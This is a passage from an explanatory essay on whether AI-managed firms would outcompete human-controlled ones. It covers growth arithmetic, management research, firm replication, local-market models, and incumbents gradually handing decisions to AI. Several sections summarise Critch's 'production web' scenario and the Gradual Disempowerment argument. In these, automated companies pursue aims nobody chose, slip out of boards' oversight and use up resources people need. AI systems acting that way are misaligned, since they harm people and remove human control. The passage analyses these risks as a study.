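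A firm with lower costs can grow faster by reinvesting the extra profit. In the invented example of three firms, the AI-managed one made each unit for $6.80 and its human-controlled rival, with the same AI, for $7.00. If both charge the same price and reinvest all their profits, the AI-managed firm's yearly growth rate is higher by 20 cents divided by the capital needed for each unit of yearly output. At $2 of capital per unit, it grows 10 percentage points faster and takes 46 years to reach half the market. A software firm that needs only 40 cents of capital per unit would grow 50 points faster and take nine years. A steelworks that needs $10 would take 230 years. If both firms pay out half their profits as dividends, all these times double.

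Displacement could happen sooner in the slow cases if prices fall. At a price of $6.90, the AI-managed firm earns 10 cents a unit and its rival loses 10 cents. The rival may then close as soon as its lenders refuse to lend it more, long before the curve implies it would.

### Why good management spreads slowly

Gaps in real industries are far larger than 20 cents in $7. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Plants also typically keep 60 to 80 per cent of their lead or lag from one year to the next. If selection were rapid, many of the weaker plants would have closed.

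Competition narrows efficiency gaps between firms where customers can switch suppliers easily. Syverson studied ready-mixed concrete, which trucks can't carry far before it sets, and found smaller gaps where many plants were close together. AI-managed firms should therefore displace rivals fastest in markets where customers can switch easily.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested whether management accounts for some of these differences. From 2008 they gave textile plants near Mumbai free consulting that helped them adopt practices such as recording defects, tracking stock and maintaining machines before they broke down. A control group received only a short diagnosis of its problems. In the first year, productivity rose by 17 per cent at the plants that got the full treatment. The experiment included only 20 plants, but the comparison was fair because the researchers assigned the treatment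 at random.

The owners hadn't adopted these practices earlier, mainly because they didn't know about them or doubted that they would pay. Competition hadn't driven out the badly run firms because the well-run ones had trouble growing. Owners were reluctant to trust anyone outside the family with senior jobs, and a firm's size was more closely related to the number of male relatives available than to how well it was managed. An AI manager that owners trusted would remove this limit, so well-run firms that used one could grow and displace the others faster.

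When Bloom and colleagues went back in 2017, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still clearly ahead of the control group. The practices had spread to other plants in the same firms but hardly at all to other firms. Two of the most common reasons for dropping practices were that a manager had left and that directors had too little time. An AI manager can't leave for a better job, and a firm can run more copies of it when it needs more management time. But an AI manager can still lose good practices, as Luna did when it forgot its own staff handbook.

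Reorganising a company around AI is also expensive. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, point out that it takes skilled people away from work that brings in money now. A company that sells a million units a year and saves 20 cents on each by handing decisions to AI would need five years to recover a changeover cost of $1 million. A new firm can design its work around AI from the start, but it has to spend money finding customers, which the old company already has.

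Patents would protect an AI-managed firm's products better than its way of managing. European law excludes business methods as such from patents, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 2014, American courts have rejected many patents on abstract ideas that a computer merely carries out. If a firm has a strong patent, the usual term of 20 years is long enough for a lead of 25 points to take it from 1 to 60 per cent of the market.

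Data may be a stronger barrier. Dwarkesh Patel expects intellectual property, including industry-specific data, to become the main protection for automated firms, because their rivals can hire equally good AI workers. Chatterji and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that capable AI could uncover competitors' secrets so easily that no firm could keep them. Access to computing power would matter most if the best models were scarce. A developer might keep its best model for its own companies, or sell access to the highest bidders, which would be the firms that earn most from each hour of computing. Those firms could well have human directors.

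### Firms that can copy themselves

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gives a more basic reason why selection has done so little for companies. Evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and Branwen argues that companies lack replication. They differ from one another and go bankrupt, but a successful company can't make another one like itself. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, an online essay, also argues that companies can't replicate, because much of a company's personality comes from its top officers and a chief executive can't be copied.

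Suppose a company is 50 per cent more productive than its rivals, and each subsidiary keeps half of its parent's advantage. The first generation of subsidiaries is then 25 per cent more productive than its rivals, the second 12.5 per cent, and the third about 6 per cent. If each generation kept 98 per cent of the advantage, the third would still be 47 per cent more productive.

AI could make copying that accurate for the part of a company that is software. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (recorded in 2024), Branwen expected firms to copy whole groups of models that work well together, such as a manager, a programmer and a lawyer. Firms could randomly change each copy and keep whichever performed best. They still couldn't copy a shop's lease, staff or regular customers.

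Selection among a chain's branches can be much more informative than bankruptcy. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a business whose only feedback is whether it fails, which gives it a single yes or no for millions of decisions. Suppose instead that a chain gives 100 shops slightly different versions of its AI management, and the versions' true effects on profit have a standard deviation of 5 per cent. If luck adds variation with the same standard deviation, the version with the best results will really be about 9 per cent better than the average one. Five rounds of copying the best version and varying it again would raise profits by about half, if useful variations didn't run out.

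A human-controlled chain could run the same contest with the same AI. Its director would approve the rules, or the winning version once a year, which takes little time. Branwen even suggested that firms led by a person with good taste and long-term vision would beat firms made up entirely of AIs, because the AIs would make short-sighted choices that were easy to justify. AI has improved greatly since then, and most of the simulations of AI-run companies cover less than two years, which is too short to test long-term vision.

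The larger difficulty for an AI-managed firm is that competitors can copy it too. In Alchian's comparison with biology, imitation plays the role of heredity, since firms adopt whatever seems to have made others successful. AI should make imitation easier. Chatterji and colleagues note that what a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone who has the weights can copy the skill without anyone having to explain it. A developer that rents a good AI manager to one company can also rent it to all of that company's competitors.

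Imitation can greatly limit the market share that a faster-growing firm gains. Suppose an AI-managed firm has 1 per cent of the market and a lead of 50 percentage points in annual growth, but rivals halve that lead every two years by imitating it. Its share will level off at about 4 per cent. To eventually reach half the market, the firm would need a lead that took about six and a half years to halve.

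The outcome also depends on what the rivals copy. If they rent the same AI and keep their directors, the industry becomes more efficient and stays under human control. If the advantage came from removing the director, they can remove theirs too.

### Does competition itself remove human control?

Some researchers expect competition to push companies to remove their directors. The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several versions of one story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The automated ones start trading mainly with one another in materials, construction and utilities, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.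 Their boards can no longer tell whether they are serving people. Because goods are cheap and plentiful, nobody can prove harm in court. Eventually, the companies use up resources that people need to live.

Critch changes the details from version to version. Managers lose their jobs before engineers in one version and after them in another. Human-run banks are too slow for the automated companies, so the companies stop using them in one version, while some banks automate in another. The outcome is the same, and Critch concludes that correcting or closing a single company would not be enough, because others would take over its part in the process.

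*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace people in these roles, much of that need disappears, and organisations that keep people involved anyway have to compete with others that don't. Losses of human influence can also reinforce one another. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen when citizens ask it to restrain those companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies such dangers as systemic because they can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

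Giving up human control doesn't always benefit a firm, though these arguments depend on it doing so. A human director who reviews only proposals that could ruin the company may save it more money than they cost, and competition would then favour firms that keep one. Competitive pressure is strongest against human control that protects people outside the firm, because a director who mainly prevents harm to the public is an expense that a less careful rival doesn't have.

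Automation also need not harm a company's owners. If its AI manager serves them faithfully, a fully automated company can be as efficient as any other and still pay them dividends. Critch's ending depends on companies pursuing aims that nobody chose or fully understands. Faithful management is a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because people who own no shares would lose influence even if every AI manager were loyal.

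In a November 2026 essay, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with forecasts of a rapid transformation. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly but its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see AI improving faster at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones, and much of a chief executive's job is open-ended.

Evidence from the Indian textile plants supports the view that organisations change slowly. Their owners had neglected profitable practices for years and later dropped half of the new ones they adopted. But slow change is a weaker obstacle for a new firm, which has no old organisation to change. It also doesn't protect human control inside an existing firm, because a busy director can start approving an AI's proposals without reading them, which requires no reorganisation.

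### When the winner depends on what other firms do

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which either of two forms of firm can win, although market selection seems to imply that one form is more efficient and will win in the end. In the model, firms that sell local services can keep a full human team that uses AI, or replace part of the team with AI. A full team costs more but earns more from each customer, for example by tailoring or checking the work. Its members also spend much of their pay locally, so each firm's payroll helps create customers for the others.

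A firm keeps its whole team if the extra margin is worth more than the payroll it could save. Write *M* for the size of the local market, *κ* for the extra margin the full team earns on each dollar of it, *K* for the cost of the full team and *d* for the share of the team that AI would replace. With fixed wages, the team is worth keeping if

*κM* > *dK*

In the central example, *κ* is 0.15 and workers add 61 cents to the local market for each dollar they earn. If a full team costs 100 and every firm keeps its full team, the market is 261. The table shows what happens if AI can replace 37.5 per cent of the team.

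| What the other firms do | Local market | Extra margin from keeping the team | Payroll saved by automating | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | 261 | 39.2 | 37.5 | Keep the team |
| Automate | 238 | 35.7 | 37.5 | Automate |

Both outcomes are stable, because a firm loses money if it automates when all the others have full teams or rebuilds its team when all the others have automated. When some firms have automated and others haven't, a firm that considers only current profits should keep its team if more than about 52 per cent of the others have kept theirs.

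Expectations can matter more than the starting mix of firms. If firms reconsider every two years on average, discount future profits at 5 per cent a year and can switch for free, Banerjee and Wang's formulas imply that almost any mix could shift toward automation or away from it, depending on what firms expect. With between 8 and 99 per cent of firms having full teams, a shared belief that the others were about to automate would be enough to make automating the profitable choice.

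However, this happens only in a narrow range. In the central example, AI has to replace between 36 and 39 per cent of the team. Below that range every firm keeps its team, and above it every firm automates. The range shrinks further if wages fall when firms automate, or if the people who lose their jobs soon find others nearby. Banerjee and Wang chose the numbers to illustrate the model rather than estimating them from firms' behaviour.

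The model also concerns who does the work rather than who manages it, and a firm with a full human team could have an AI manager. It is relevant to AI management only if human managers' spending helps support the local market, or if people with human colleagues are more likely to keep a human boss. Still, it shows why the growth formula can mislead. The formula treats the lead *g* as fixed, but in this model the sign of *g* depends on how many firms have already automated.

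### Replaced from outside or hollowed out from inside

AI-managed firms could dominate a market in two ways. New ones could take customers from human-controlled incumbents until the incumbents closed. Or the incumbents could hand decisions to AI one after another until their directors had formal authority but little real authority. Critch's two versions of what happens to the banks differ in this way.

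In a 2025 article for chief executives, the consultancy BCG imagined an insurer with no employees that settles claims within minutes and charges half the usual premium, causing its established rivals' shares to collapse. BCG acknowledged that no true AI-only firm existed yet. The price cut is implausibly large because insurers pay out most of their premiums as claims. If claims take 65 cents of every dollar of premiums, an insurer with no other costs could cut its prices by only 35 per cent, unless it chose safer customers or paid out less. A human-controlled insurer with the same AI could make most of that saving too.

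BCG advised incumbents to redesign their work around AI agents, or to build a new AI-based business alongside the old one and expand it. That may keep the entrant out, but it also moves the incumbent towards the second ending. Branwen likewise expected automation to start with ordinary workers and move upwards, because replacing people at the bottom meets less resistance. This would leave human executives in charge of a firm of AIs.

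The second ending can arrive much sooner, because no customer has to change supplier. Suppose AI-managed entrants start with 1 per cent of a market and grow 10 percentage points a year faster than their rivals. After ten years they have less than 3 per cent of the market. But if each year 7 per cent of the remaining human-controlled firms stop seriously reviewing their AI's decisions, about half of the original human-controlled firms will have stopped by then. Almost none of this change would be visible in market shares, since the companies would keep their names, owners and directors. Records of how often directors reject a proposal would be more informative.

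Over the next few years, incumbents in most industries look more likely to come under AI management themselves than to be displaced by AI-managed newcomers. They have customers, licences and credit that the newcomers lack. Human control can weaken inside them when people don't have enough time to check the work, as happened with code review at the software company that doubled its output. Newcomers have a better chance in fields such as software, where they need little capital and customers can switch quickly.

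An incumbent that hands its decisions to AI can in principle take them back, as long as it still has people who know how to run the business. Rebuilding a lost management team is slow. At the training rate used earlier to illustrate Penrose's argument, a company that had kept ten of its hundred managers would need more than eleven years to train ninety replacements.
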